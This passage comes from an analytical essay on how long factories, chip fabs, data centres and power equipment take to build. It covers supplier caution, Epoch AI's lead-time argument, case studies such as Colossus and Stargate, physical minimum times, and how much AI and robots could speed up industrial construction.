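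Intel can't recover all the lost time either. In October 2026, it had only just installed the first major structural truss. Tim Bubb, a county commissioner, told WVXU that as far as he knew, Intel hadn't ordered the fab's machines, which take about two years to arrive. If Intel ordered them in late 2026 and needed one to two years after delivery to reach volume production, it would get there between late 2029 and late 2030. That is at best a year or two ahead of the current plan, unless Intel diverts machines from another site. Some suppliers that planned to open near the fab are also waiting.

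### Why equipment makers expand cautiously

A company that makes turbines or chip tools faces the same problem as Intel, but its customers can disappear all at once. This has happened to gas turbine makers before. *Gas Turbines* (abhayterminal, 2026), a student's investment newsletter, describes how electricity deregulation in the 1990s created independent power companies that wanted plants they could build quickly and cheaply. Turbine orders reached about 89 GW in 2001, and manufacturers built new factories to keep up. Many buyers were speculators with weak finances. When the energy company Enron collapsed and it became clear that developers had built too many plants, orders dried up and the new factories stood empty.

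General Electric (GE), whose power business is now GE Vernova, misjudged demand again in the 2010s. In 2015 it bought the power business of the French company Alstom, partly because it expected demand for gas and coal plants to continue. *General Electric Misread the Energy Transition* (Buckley, Hipple and Sanzillo, 2019) puts the price at $13.7 billion, including stakes in joint ventures. In March 2017, GE forecast orders of about 78 GW a year for new plants over the following decade. By the end of that year, it had cut its 2017 forecast to 40 GW, the lowest level in 20 years.

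In 2018 GE wrote down the value of its businesses by about $23 billion ($22.4 billion for the full year, according to Aenert). The write-down was of goodwill, the part of a purchase price that exceeds the book value of what the buyer gets, so it reflected overpaying for companies, mainly Alstom, more than building too many factories. Weak demand was only one of GE's problems. Power Magazine's *Financial and Gas Turbine Blade Troubles Plague GE Power* (2019) also cites faults in an important turbine model and poor project execution, and GE acknowledged "some issues of our own doing" in its *2018 Annual Report*. Still, GE cut 12,000 jobs in the power division, and managers who lived through the cuts have reason to distrust forecasts.

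Buckley and colleagues saw the collapse as a sign that the world was moving away from fossil fuels. But turbine orders were back to about 100 GW by 2025, so these critics seem to have underestimated demand in 2019, two years after GE overestimated it. A factory can run for decades, so a manufacturer deciding whether to build one has to predict demand far beyond its current backlog.

According to abhayterminal, this history explains why manufacturers now prefer weekend shifts, restarted production lines and extra machines in existing buildings, most of which they can reverse. Mitsubishi's management reportedly said it was unclear whether high demand would last. Siemens Energy is less cautious and is investing $1 billion in its American factories. The three companies that dominate the market also profit from the higher prices the shortage causes, which may be another reason to limit expansion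 besides fear of overcapacity.

### Making customers share the risk

Customers can get manufacturers to expand by taking on some of the risk. At the prices expected for 2027, the deposit on turbines for a 1 GW plant would be $120 million to $150 million. If the deposit is non-refundable and the customer cancels, the manufacturer keeps it and can resell the production slot. The deposit protects the manufacturer less in a general slump, because there may be no other buyer and it covers only part of the lost sale.

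A customer can go further and pay for the supplier's expansion. MarketBeat's *Intel Sees Data Center Chip Shortage Lasting Into 2027 Despite Capacity Push* (2026) reports that by December 2026, Intel was asking its customers for cash to help its suppliers expand. Substrate manufacturers needed capital, and Intel was competing with other chipmakers for equipment slots. Intel had more than $50 billion in cash, so a lack of money alone can't explain the request. If demand falls, the customers will have paid for part of the unused capacity.

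Early payments from customers can save time because the supplier no longer has to wait for proof of demand. They don't make the factory faster to build, and a customer who pays early gives up the option to wait.

### Epoch AI's argument about AI investment

In 2025, Epoch AI applied similar reasoning to the computing capacity of AI companies. Increasing a company's capacity a thousandfold would cost at least a thousand times as much, and nobody knows whether the returns would justify it. Epoch AI therefore expects investors to expand perhaps tenfold at a time, checking the returns from each step before deciding on the next. Larger steps take longer to build, so investors wait longer to learn whether each one paid off.

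| Main constraint | Company's investment in computing | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting AI chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying AI chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power station | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Significantly upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
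| Building a new cutting-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The lead time grows from almost nothing at $30 million to four or five years at $300 billion. That range spans four tenfold increases, so Epoch AI estimates about one extra year for each. But more than half of the added time comes in the last step, from $30 billion to $300 billion, when upgrading old fabs is no longer enough.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing capacity in 2025 and was multiplying it by 2.2 each year. At that rate, it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this to about 2035. Adding one year for each tenfold increase in capacity would move the date only to about 2032, because a trillion dollars is less than two tenfold increases away. Epoch AI's projected delay is longer because it accumulates as capacity grows.

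This estimate is rough. Epoch AI's main estimate is that each tenfold increase adds a year, but its discussion of possible errors says the figure might be 4 months instead of 8. It also warns that the slowdown applies to a company's total computing capacity, so training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if companies gave them a larger share. Better benchmarks might let investors judge returns before a product is released, and enough money or political pressure could shorten construction. But Epoch AI may have missed some bottlenecks, such as training enough workers.

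Longer lead times slow growth much more if investors wait for the results of one expansion before starting the next. Suppose three hypothetical expansions have lead times of two, three and four years, and investors need a year to judge each one. The third opens after 11 years if they wait for each result, but after six if they start a new expansion every year regardless.

Spending in 2026 shows little sign of slowing so far. Early in the year, abhayterminal estimated that the largest cloud companies' capital spending was $400 billion in 2025 and would rise to $600 billion in 2026 and approach $750 billion by 2028. Tom's Hardware later reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025. This increase can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's rate of 2.2 times a year, which measures growth in one company's stock of computing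 capacity. The spending also covers buildings and higher equipment prices, and some of it pays for capacity that will open years later.

Customers who reserve turbines for 2031 are committing money before they see the returns on their current data centres, so they are waiting less than Epoch AI assumes. But a reservation commits only part of the money, and buyers can still change their minds, as SoftBank did when it revised its data centre purchases.

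## How fast can a large factory or data centre be built?

A large factory or data centre usually takes one to two years to build. The fastest cases took four to six months, although those figures leave out some of the work. Gigawatt data centres have taken just over one to about two and a half years to reach that size.

### Typical times

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, an essay on how fast an automated economy could grow, says most factories take one to two years to build and that best practice for a large industrial plant is about six months. American manufacturing projects over $100 million take longer, averaging 27.7 months according to the Census Bureau. Data centres take 12 to 18 months, according to the data company Sightline Climate, cited in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

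A data centre is easier to build quickly than a factory of the same cost because much of the cost is computers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the cost of a gigawatt of servers at about $44 billion, including $30 billion for computer hardware. Crews install identical racks in similar halls. One hall can start work before the next is finished, whereas a car factory can't sell anything until the whole line works.

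Data centres seem to be getting faster to build, but many still open late. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) reports that build times have fallen by five months for projects that break ground. The Financial Times used data from SynMax, which sells satellite analysis, to report possible delays at 40% of sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. The companies denied being behind schedule. Both findings could be right, because a developer can build faster than before and still miss an ambitious date.

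Projects that never start are a separate problem. In February 2026, Sightline found no sign of construction for up to 11 GW of data centres due to open that year. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, replied that most were speculative projects that nobody should have expected to open in 2026.

### Tesla's Shanghai factory

The essay's example of best practice is Tesla's factory in Shanghai, built in 168 days. That is five and a half months if they were calendar days. If they were working days, it is about six and a half months with a six-day week, or nearly eight with a five-day week.

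The choice of end date matters more when measuring construction time. Tesla broke ground in January 2019 and delivered the first cars from the factory at the end of December, so it took almost a year to reach useful operation. Even then, production was only starting to ramp up.

Tesla had also been making the same car in California since 2017, so its engineers could copy a working design and avoid many early mistakes. The Shanghai government supported the project and had a site ready. Tesla began moving machinery in during the spring, while construction continued. It relied on imported parts at first, so production didn't have to wait for a complete set of Chinese suppliers. The factory is good evidence that a company with government support can copy an existing car plant in about a year. A plant for a new product would probably take longer.

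### Colossus in 122 days

Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) built the Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, to train AI models. Its first cluster, of about 100,000 AI chips, took 122 days to build, compared with about two years for a typical project of that size, according to Epoch AI.

Satellite images and company statements roughly support the claim. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of construction to 24 April 2024, so the 122 days ended on 24 August. Epoch AI estimates that the computers had 35 MW of power on 11 August and 139 MW by 2 September, enough for roughly 100,000 of the chips.

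xAI didn't have to put up a building, because it converted a former Electrolux appliance factory. *The Factory That Changed Everything*, a newsletter article, describes 785,000 square feet of industrial space, empty since 2020, with floors strong enough for server racks and an industrial electricity supply. It says a holding company bought the factory in December 2023 and that xAI had been building for six months by June 2024. Counted from the purchase, the first cluster took eight or nine months. The article's dates are hard to verify, and buying a building isn't the same as starting work on it, but the 122 days clearly exclude the search for a site.

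They probably also exclude part of the six months that Epoch AI allows for buying AI chips. xAI must have either ordered its chips before construction began or received them unusually quickly.

The electricity supply was partly temporary. According to Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, xAI brought in mobile gas generators because utilities had indicated that power for the first cluster would take years. Cleanview contrasts xAI's four months with waits of more than five years in Virginia and on the PJM grid. But the four months is a construction time and the five years is a wait for a grid connection, so the comparison shows how much time the generators saved, not how much faster xAI's crews were. According to the newsletter article, the Tennessee Valley Authority approved the first phase of grid power 11 months after the purchase, which would be about November 2024, when the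 first cluster was already running.

Environmental groups have brought legal challenges over gas turbines that xAI ran without permits, according to Baxtel's *xAI*, an entry in a data centre directory. If the turbines needed an air permit, xAI built faster partly by skipping a step that other builders have to complete. For its next site, Colossus 2, xAI installed turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* suggests it may have done this to get approval faster.

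It is fairer to compare how long each company took to reach a similar size. According to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*, SemiAnalysis estimated that xAI needed six months to bring Colossus 2 to 200 MW, while large clusters built by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took about 15. Epoch AI's dates give nearly eight months for Colossus 2 to reach 239 MW and about ten for the first Colossus to reach 278 MW. Comparing Epoch AI's dates with the 15-month estimate, xAI was roughly five to seven months faster than its rivals, a much smaller lead than "122 days instead of two years" implies.

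### Gigawatt data centres

In November 2025, Epoch AI (2025) reported that companies could build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less, and it forecast when five American sites would reach that size. The forecasts are for facility power, which includes cooling. The actual dates in the table are estimates based on the power available to the computers, multiplied by Epoch AI's usual allowance of 1.2 or 1.4.

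| Site | Start of construction | Forecast date for 1 GW | Date reached | Time from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | February 2026 | April–June 2026 | 13–16 months |
| Amazon, New Carlisle, Indiana | February 2024 | January 2026 | March 2026 | 25 months |
| Stargate, Abilene, Texas | Spring 2024 | July 2026 | By November 2026 | About 2.5 years |
| Microsoft, Fayetteville, Georgia | – | March 2026 | Still below 1 GW in late 2026 | – |
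| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | – | May 2026 | Still below 1 GW in late 2026 | – |

Only Colossus 2 reached a gigawatt within two years, and it also started with an existing building. None of the five sites met the forecast, although Epoch AI made it only two to eight months ahead. Meta fell short partly because Epoch AI later excluded some of Meta's buildings from the count.

These dates are approximate. Epoch AI generally assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, unless the cooling or power equipment is late. About 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

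Early progress can be misleading, as it was at Abilene. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that Crusoe, the developer, had thousands of people working around the clock, and that the first two buildings were running 12 months after crews began putting them up. Epoch AI estimated that four of the eight buildings were operating by April 2026. According to its *Changelog*, it later cut that estimate to two because a post by Oracle, which owns the computers, implied that only about 200 MW was running. It also moved its date for the last two buildings from July to November.

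The reported build time for a data centre also depends on which date counts as the start. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reports that Amazon started building at New Carlisle in September 2024 and had seven buildings running within seven months. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* counts from land clearing in February 2024 and reports the same seven buildings in operation by June 2025, 16 months later.

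The next sites will be larger and aren't due to open much faster. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists five more sites of 1.2 to 2.2 GW each, where construction began between mid-2025 and early 2026. Epoch AI expects all five to be complete in late 2028, about three years after construction began. At least three of Stargate's seven sites plan to avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating their own power from gas, if the developers can get turbines in time.

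### The first unit and the hundredth

A builder's first plant is a poor guide to its hundredth. If the time to build falls by a fraction p each time the number completed doubles, then:

time for unit n = time for the first × (1 − p)^(log₂ n)

Komanoff's figure for American reactors was a 7% saving with each doubling of the number built. At that rate, the hundredth unit would take 62% as long to build as the first. If each doubling saved 20%, it would take 23% as long. The 20% rate is more plausible for something workers make repeatedly in one place with the same tools than for buildings on a hundred different sites.

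People can also easily confuse how often a company finishes buildings with how long each one takes. Suppose a company starts one building a week and each takes a year. After the first year it finishes one every week, with 52 under construction at any time, but a buyer who needs a single building still waits a year. With enough crews and equipment, the company could halve the time between completions by running twice as many sites.

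Data centres show this second effect. After New Carlisle's first seven buildings opened, nine more followed within nine months, because crews had been working on them at the same time. There is less evidence that each building takes less time. Epoch AI assumes that buildings 19 to 32 will take 22 months to go from foundations to operation, the same as the first 16.

xAI's record is similar. It added about 1 MW of computers a day up to the first big milestone at each of its sites: 139 MW in 131 days at Colossus and 239 MW in 233 days at Colossus 2. The second project started no faster than the first. By June 2026, however, Colossus 2 had averaged 2 MW a day since land clearing, so xAI did speed up as the site grew.

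### What crashing can buy

Crashing a project, or paying to finish it sooner, can mean adding shifts, hiring larger crews, prefabricating parts or buying faster delivery. The best place to start is the step on the critical path where time is cheapest:

cost per month saved = (cost when fast − normal cost) ÷ (normal time − fast time)

Suppose a factory takes 14 months to build and wire, its machinery arrives after 12 months, and testing takes 2 more months, so the whole project takes 16 months. Suppose also that opening a month sooner is worth $6 million to the owner (all these numbers are invented).

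| Next change | Extra cost | Project length afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16 months |
| Prefabricate the frame | $2 million | 15 months |
| Add a second shift for wiring and pipes | $4 million | 14 months |
| Add a third shift | $7 million | 14 months |
| Add a third shift and speed up the machinery | $10 million | 13 months |

Adding a third shift saves no time by itself because the machinery hasn't arrived yet. Speeding up both construction and machinery delivery would cost $10 million and save a month worth $6 million, so the owner should stop at 14 months.

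Each method also gets less effective the more an owner uses it. Suppose a crew goes from 40 hours a week to 60, with overtime paid at one and a half times the normal wage, and tiredness cuts its weekly output to 51 hours' worth. The work goes 28% faster but costs 37% more in wages. Extra workers get in each other's way. If doubling the crew cuts each person's output by a fifth, the job takes 63% as long and needs 25% more labour. If doubling it again cuts each person's output to half the original level, the job takes half as long as it would with the original crew and needs twice the labour. Eventually, adding another worker slows the whole job down.

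Prefabrication avoids some of the crowding because workers can make walls or bundles of pipes off site while crews are still digging foundations. But their factory needs final drawings early, and a late or badly made module can delay construction, as happened at Vogtle.

AI companies have unusually strong reasons to pay for speed. At 8% interest, leaving a gigawatt of servers bought for $44 billion idle would cost about $290 million a month in interest. That is about 2% of the $14 billion spent on everything except the computer hardware. An owner whose chips have already arrived could spend that much more on construction to finish a month sooner and roughly break even, before counting any revenue. In most factories, the equipment left idle by a construction delay is much less expensive.

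### Which steps have a physical minimum?

Some steps take time no matter how many people are available. The durations here are rough figures for common methods, and most of these steps have a substitute.

| Step | Usual time | Ways to shorten or avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete hardening | 1–7 days before the next step | Faster cement, heat, precast parts, a steel frame |
| Concrete floor drying before a sealed coating | About a month per inch (2.5 cm) of thickness | Dehumidifiers, moisture barriers |
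| Drying and heating a furnace lining | Days to 2 weeks, but 2–3 months for some coke ovens | Bricks or shapes that a factory has already fired |
| Drying a large transformer | Several days to 2 weeks | Drying with hot solvent vapour, using a spare transformer |
| Testing a whole plant | Weeks for a data centre, months for a reactor | Testing each section as crews finish it |
| Endurance run | Often 7–30 days | A shorter run, or selling the output during the run |

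An ordinary factory has no furnace lining to dry and can receive its transformer ready-made. The unavoidable waits for concrete to cure and tests to run might total one to three months, a small part of the one to two years that most factories take to build. Chip fabs are an exception, because a wafer takes about three months to process.

Concrete is often blamed for a month's delay because engineers specify its strength at 28 days. But that is the age at which laboratories usually crush samples to check the mix, and crews rarely have to wait for it. For ordinary cement kept moist at normal temperatures, engineers often use this formula:

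strength after t days ÷ strength at 28 days = t ÷ (4 + 0.85t)

For a fast-hardening cement, the constants are 2.3 and 0.92.

| Age | Ordinary cement | Fast-hardening cement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 21% | 31% |
| 3 days | 46% | 59% |
| 7 days | 70% | 80% |
| 14 days | 88% | 92% |
| 28 days | 100% | 100% |

Crews can often remove the moulds from the sides of a concrete wall a day after pouring it. They can start the next storey within a few days if they leave props under the new floor. Builders of concrete towers often complete a floor a week, which would be impossible if each floor had to harden for a month first. Ten successive pours would take at least 280 days with a 28-day wait after each, and at least 30 days with a three-day wait.

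Concrete can still cause longer delays. It hardens slowly in cold weather, and very thick foundations have to cool gradually or they crack. Concrete also takes much longer to dry than to harden, so a thick floor that needs a sealed coating can delay a factory for months if nobody has planned for the drying time.

Furnace linings have to dry slowly because water trapped inside can turn to steam and burst them. Operators raise the temperature in stages and hold it steady at each stage while moisture escapes. Heat takes roughly four times as long to spread through a lining twice as thick, so extra burners don't help much. Coke ovens, which bake coal for steelmaking, take longer still when their bricks are made of silica, because silica expands unevenly as it warms and could crack.

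A transformer's paper insulation also has to dry from the inside out. Hot solvent vapour heats it more evenly than air does and can save several days. But a large transformer takes around three months to make, and the wait in the queue is much longer, so faster drying would barely shorten delivery times.

Endurance tests are harder to shorten because their length is part of what they prove. A new power station in China, for example, typically has to run at full load for 168 hours. If failures happen at random, on average once every m days, and each one restarts a test of T days, then the expected time to pass is:

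m × (e^(T/m) − 1)

A plant that fails every 60 days on average would take 39 days to pass a 30-day test, while one that fails every 15 days would take 96 days. More reliable equipment therefore shortens the test without changing its rules.

A shorter test gives weaker evidence that a plant is reliable. If a plant runs for 30 days without failing, its owner can be 95% confident that failures will come at least 10 days apart on average. After a 7-day run, the figure is only a little over 2 days. An owner with ten identical machines could run them all for three days and learn as much about random failures as from running one for 30 days, but the three-day test wouldn't reveal a part that wears out in its third week.

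## Which delays could AI-directed industry remove?

If AI did all the office and engineering work on a large plant, design and paperwork could take weeks instead of months or years. Official decisions would take nearly as long as they do now unless governments changed their procedures. Buyers would still have to wait for turbines and transformers until factories made more of them. Capable robots could save a lot of time on site and help factories expand, but companies would first have to build the robots.

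The steps that AI can't speed up would soon make up most of the schedule. Suppose a project consists of steps that follow one another, and AI makes the steps that fill 70% of its schedule ten times faster. If the project used to take 100 weeks, it would now take 30 weeks for the unchanged steps and 7 for the others, so it would run 2.7 times as fast. More generally, if a share f of the schedule runs s times faster, then:

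overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

Even if the steps that make up 70% of the schedule took no time, the project would run only 3.3 times as fast. If AI could speed up only 30% of the schedule tenfold, the project would run 1.4 times as fast. These figures assume that steps happen one after another. When they overlap, faster site work may save no time if the plant is still waiting for a transformer.

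### Design and permit documents

The first case is AI that does everything people now do at a computer, while people still build the plant and officials still approve it. Design time would probably shrink the most, because design is mostly calculation, drawing and checking. Faster design would also save some time during construction, since Vogtle and Darlington were both delayed by unfinished designs. If finishing a design took weeks, owners would have little reason to start building before it was done. People would still have to drill for soil samples and test new components, so a first-of-a-kind reactor would gain less than a copy of an existing plant.

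Permit documents should also get much faster to write. In March 2026, the US Department of Energy announced the results of a test in which Gordian, an AI tool from the start-up Everstar, converted an existing safety analysis for a high-temperature gas reactor into sections of a licence application (Smith 2026, *DOE Demonstrates AI Tool to Accelerate Nuclear Reactor Licensing*). Gordian produced a 208-page draft in a day and listed information that a complete application would still need. A team of people would normally take four to six weeks, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*. A specialist who checked the draft found that it met professional standards, according to Tomorrow's World Today's *U.S. Leverages AI to Make Nuclear Licensing More Accurate and Efficient*.

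These claims come from the department and its partners, and concern one document. Engineers had already done the safety analysis, which is probably the harder part. The time saved is also short compared with the rest of a reactor project. Five weeks is about 7% of the 16 months that the Tennessee Valley Authority waited for its permit at Clinch River.

The larger claims are forecasts. A study by the National Reactor Innovation Center, also cited by Tomorrow's World Today, suggests that such tools could eventually halve the time needed to write and review documents. Everstar (2026) aims to speed up licensing, design, manufacturing and operations tenfold. The licensing test was its first public milestone, so the manufacturing speedup is still only an ambition.

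AI could also make reviews longer by making documents easier to write. If an applicant can add 1,000 pages with almost no effort, and opponents can use AI to write detailed objections, the agency has more to read. The agency can use AI too, but Nicholas Buggs, a technology official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, said the commission's experts always check the output.

### Grid studies and official decisions

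Grid connection studies provide better evidence, because operators have used automation on real queues. *Commissioner Rosner's Letters to ISOs/RTOs Regarding Interconnection Automation* (2025) describes a software tool that reproduced a study of a large group of projects in 10 days, with largely similar results. The original study had taken nearly two years.

Rosner, a federal energy commissioner, cited a presentation at MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States. According to RTO Insider's *MISO*, the operator found the software, called SUGAR, an effective alternative to its earlier simulations. But repeating a finished study is easier than doing a new one, because engineers have already collected and corrected the data. The original study's two years probably also included time spent waiting for developers.

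MISO aims to cut the whole interconnection process from three or four years to one by its 2028 group of projects, partly by limiting how many can apply, according to S&P Global. Westphal's *Accelerating the Interconnection Process with Advanced Software and Automation* gives about 100 days for the first phase of that one-year process and 105 for the second. Each phase would therefore still take much longer than the 10 days the software needed for the study.

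MISO's progress has been uneven. RTO Insider's *MISO’s 2022 and 2023 Queue Study Cycles Delayed Again* reported that two groups of projects had fallen behind schedule while MISO was still trying to get results from its new automated process. MISO (2026) told federal regulators in May that the technology was now producing study results in record time, but MISO was answering a complaint and had reason to stress its successes.

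The Southwest Power Pool, another grid operator in the central United States, studied 340 GW of projects in two years. Grid Strategies' *Generator Interconnection Interim Progress Report* attributes this to both automation and a more efficient process, so it is unclear how much the automation contributed. Hitachi advertises an 80% reduction in analysis time from its AI system at the same operator, but that figure is a target.

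AI could help most where engineers are scarce. An executive at the California utility PG&E said the company couldn't hire transmission planners fast enough, according to Broadband Breakfast's *A California Utility, Its Grid Operator and Google on AI Power Demand* (2026). Amazon's cloud business, AWS, says its AI agents cut data preparation for interconnection studies at the utility Duke Energy from about two weeks to hours. T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies* reports that Duke's engineers still make the final decisions. If engineers spend less time on each study, they can complete more studies a year, which also shortens the queue.

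Changing the rules could save more time than any of these tools has saved so far. PJM uses an AI tool from Google to review applications but is still evaluating its effect, according to PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle of Reformed Interconnection* (2026). On 16 November, PJM (2026) proposed to cut its study process from two years to one by assessing power stations and large users together and asking for financial commitments earlier. A trade group for data centres had warned that combining the studies could lengthen delays, according to The Business Times' *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times*.

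Adopting faster rules also takes time. PJM asked federal regulators to rule within 120 days, but it doesn't expect the first application window to open until late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). The first one-year studies would therefore finish around the end of 2028. In June, the regulators had issued orders meant to get large users' requests for power handled within 90 days, as The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. acts to accelerate power grid hook-ups for AI data centers* reports.

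Even if grid-connection studies were instant, many projects would remain unbuilt. Since 2020, PJM's studies have led to signed agreements for 103 GW of new generation. POWER's *PJM’s First Reformed Queue Cycle Draws 811 Projects, 220 GW* reports that 23 GW of this was in service by March 2026, developers had withdrawn 26 GW, and the other 54 GW needed nothing more from PJM. Many of those projects were late, and developers said permits were their biggest obstacle. PJM has an interest in blaming others for the delays, but its studies can't be holding up projects that have already completed them.

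AI could prepare an official's briefing in minutes and answer thousands of public comments in a day, but the law often sets a minimum comment period, and people need time to read a proposal before they can object to it. Some delays are also political choices, like the pause on data centre connections in Texas. Letting AI make routine approvals would save far more time, but a government would first have to decide that this was safe and legitimate.

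### Equipment, site work and the ramp with human builders

Equipment queues would shrink more slowly than paperwork delays. AI could schedule furnaces better, find the causes of faulty castings and help new suppliers meet a manufacturer's standards. If this raised GE Vernova's turbine output by 30%, from 20 GW a year to 26, a queue of 116 GW would take 4.5 years to clear instead of 5.8. But buyers who expected AI to increase demand for electricity might order more turbines. AI could also redesign a plant around equipment that is available sooner, such as the mobile generators that xAI used in Memphis.

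On site, AI could save the most time by reducing how long crews wait for materials, tools or one another, the main cause of idle hours at American nuclear sites. AI that tracked every delivery and crew could prevent much of this waiting, and would help most at the sites with the worst coordination. Evidence from modern sites suggests smaller gains from better scheduling. On the fab that McKinsey described, central tracking of progress and risks saved eight weeks, about 8% of a typical American fab's two-year construction time.

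Commissioning would take less time if AI found faults in test data immediately, but engineers would still have to run the tests. Faster analysis and better-chosen experiments would also shorten a fab's production ramp-up, but each wafer would still take about three months to get through the factory.

### What capable robots would add

In the second case, AI also controls robots that can do most manual jobs. Robots could work day and night, and a new robot could use skills that others had already learned. An American fab site with plenty of robots might at least match the Taiwanese pace of construction. Each additional robot would help less, because robots would get in each other's way as people do.

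Robots that place solar panels and excavators that dig without a driver are early versions of AI-directed industry, and each speeds up one task. Suppose placing panels takes 40% of a solar farm's 12-month construction time, and a robot does it twice as fast (these figures are invented). If the steps happen in sequence, construction takes 9.6 months, but the developer may already have waited over three years for a grid agreement. An excavator that worked 20 hours a day instead of 10 could cut three months of earthworks to six weeks, which is a small saving on a two-year project.

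Robots could also staff extra shifts at foundries and transformer factories, and eventually build new ones. Manufacturers short of skilled workers would benefit first. Those limited by furnaces, test halls or special steel would need more of them before they could shorten their order queues. Most factories take one to two years to build, so buyers wouldn't see shorter waits from new ones until well after the robots arrived.

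Official decisions, endurance tests and wafer processing would take as long as in the first case. Under today's methods, physical limits set a minimum time for the tests and the processing.

### How many robots could companies build?

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated robot production in 2025 and how fast it was growing.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
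|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The growth rate for humanoid robots is a poor guide to future growth, because production started from almost nothing and most buyers want them for research or marketing. Few of today's humanoids can do much useful work.

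The scarcest parts are reducers, precise gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb slowly. The humanoid in Epoch AI's calculation needs six reducers of one type and four of another. Suppliers make about 3 million of the first type and 2 million of the second each year. If other industries used none, that would be enough for 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the 2025 output. Highly dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot, which would lower the limit to under 170,000 a year. Warehouse robots may not need such hands, but robots that wire a fab or fit its pipes probably would.

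Suppliers can expand, so Denain and Rivière also considered a sudden surge in demand at the end of 2027. They think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, but more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Manufacturers would spend much of 2028 adding capacity, because a new robot factory takes at least 6 to 9 months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. American companies could save time by converting car plants, which takes 6 to 10 months.

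These estimates assume that people run the expansion and that robots don't yet help much to build more robots, so capable AI could exceed them. But it would still need the factories. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, and around 40,000 people to build them.

A few important projects wouldn't need many robots. Suppose a humanoid works at a person's pace for 6,000 hours a year. Exyte's figure for a large fab is 30 to 40 million hours of work, so 5,000 to 6,700 robots could build one in a year. The 16,000 humanoids made in 2025 would be enough for two or three fabs if they had the necessary skills. The number of robots matters much more for the economy as a whole. Three million robots on the same schedule would do the work of 9 million people, and the world has more than three billion workers. The first capable robots would probably go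 to the projects where a month's delay costs the most.

### The case for small gains

An engineer who develops AI for a Samsung fab in the United States expects AI to speed up the growth of chip production only modestly. If AI did all digital office work at ten times human speed, he expects the growth rate of advanced chip capacity would rise by 20% to 30% over the next two to three years, from 14% a year to about 17% or 18%. He doesn't expect humanoid robots to change this estimate much.

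He argues that EUV machines are hard to make faster because making the parts, assembling the machines and testing them are physical processes that take time. Chipmakers also can't reach a good yield through simulation alone. A change in one step can cause a defect hundreds of steps later, sensors may miss the signal, and some failures appear only at high volume. He adds that concrete has to harden and new equipment has to run for weeks before some faults appear. As for robots, advanced fabs already run automatically apart from maintenance and repair, and companies can train entry-level technicians in a few months.

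The argument about yield is strong, since AI can't analyse a wafer that the fab hasn't finished. The argument about EUV machines is strong for the next two years but weaker after that. He would reconsider it if AI helped ASML go from about 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML already plans to expand through ordinary improvements, including cutting assembly time by about 30%, so its recent pace was not a physical limit.

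His other points are less convincing. Builders rarely have to wait a month for concrete. His case against robots is mainly about running a fab, but robots could save more time by helping to build one.

The engineer calls the total of 20% to 30% a guess, and it doesn't follow from these constraints. They could also fit a gain of 5% or 60%, depending on how much time each one takes up.

Still, the guess looks reasonable for the next few years. Capacity that grows by 14% a year is 48% larger after three years, while at 16.8% to 18.2% it would be 59% to 65% larger. Chipmakers could match that by opening all new capacity about 7 to 10 months sooner than planned, if growth then continued at 14%. AI could plausibly save that much time through faster design, better coordination and quicker production ramp-ups, as long as ASML also delivered its machines earlier. But opening every fab sooner is a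 one-time gain. To keep growth higher for a decade, the industry would have to build more fabs and tools each year, which his estimate doesn't cover.

### The case for large gains

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a research note from Forethought, estimates that AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold even before capable robots arrive. AI would monitor manual workers through cameras and microphones, advise each one in real time and coordinate whole factories. The estimate is the product of three gains.

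| Source of the gain | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | 3 times | Top firms are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 times | Office workers switch jobs once AI does their old work |

The product is 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about 10. Using the low end of each range gives about 5, and the high end gives about 15. Without the extra workers, the range is 2.6 to 7.4. They call their note rough and say they aren't very confident in its methods.

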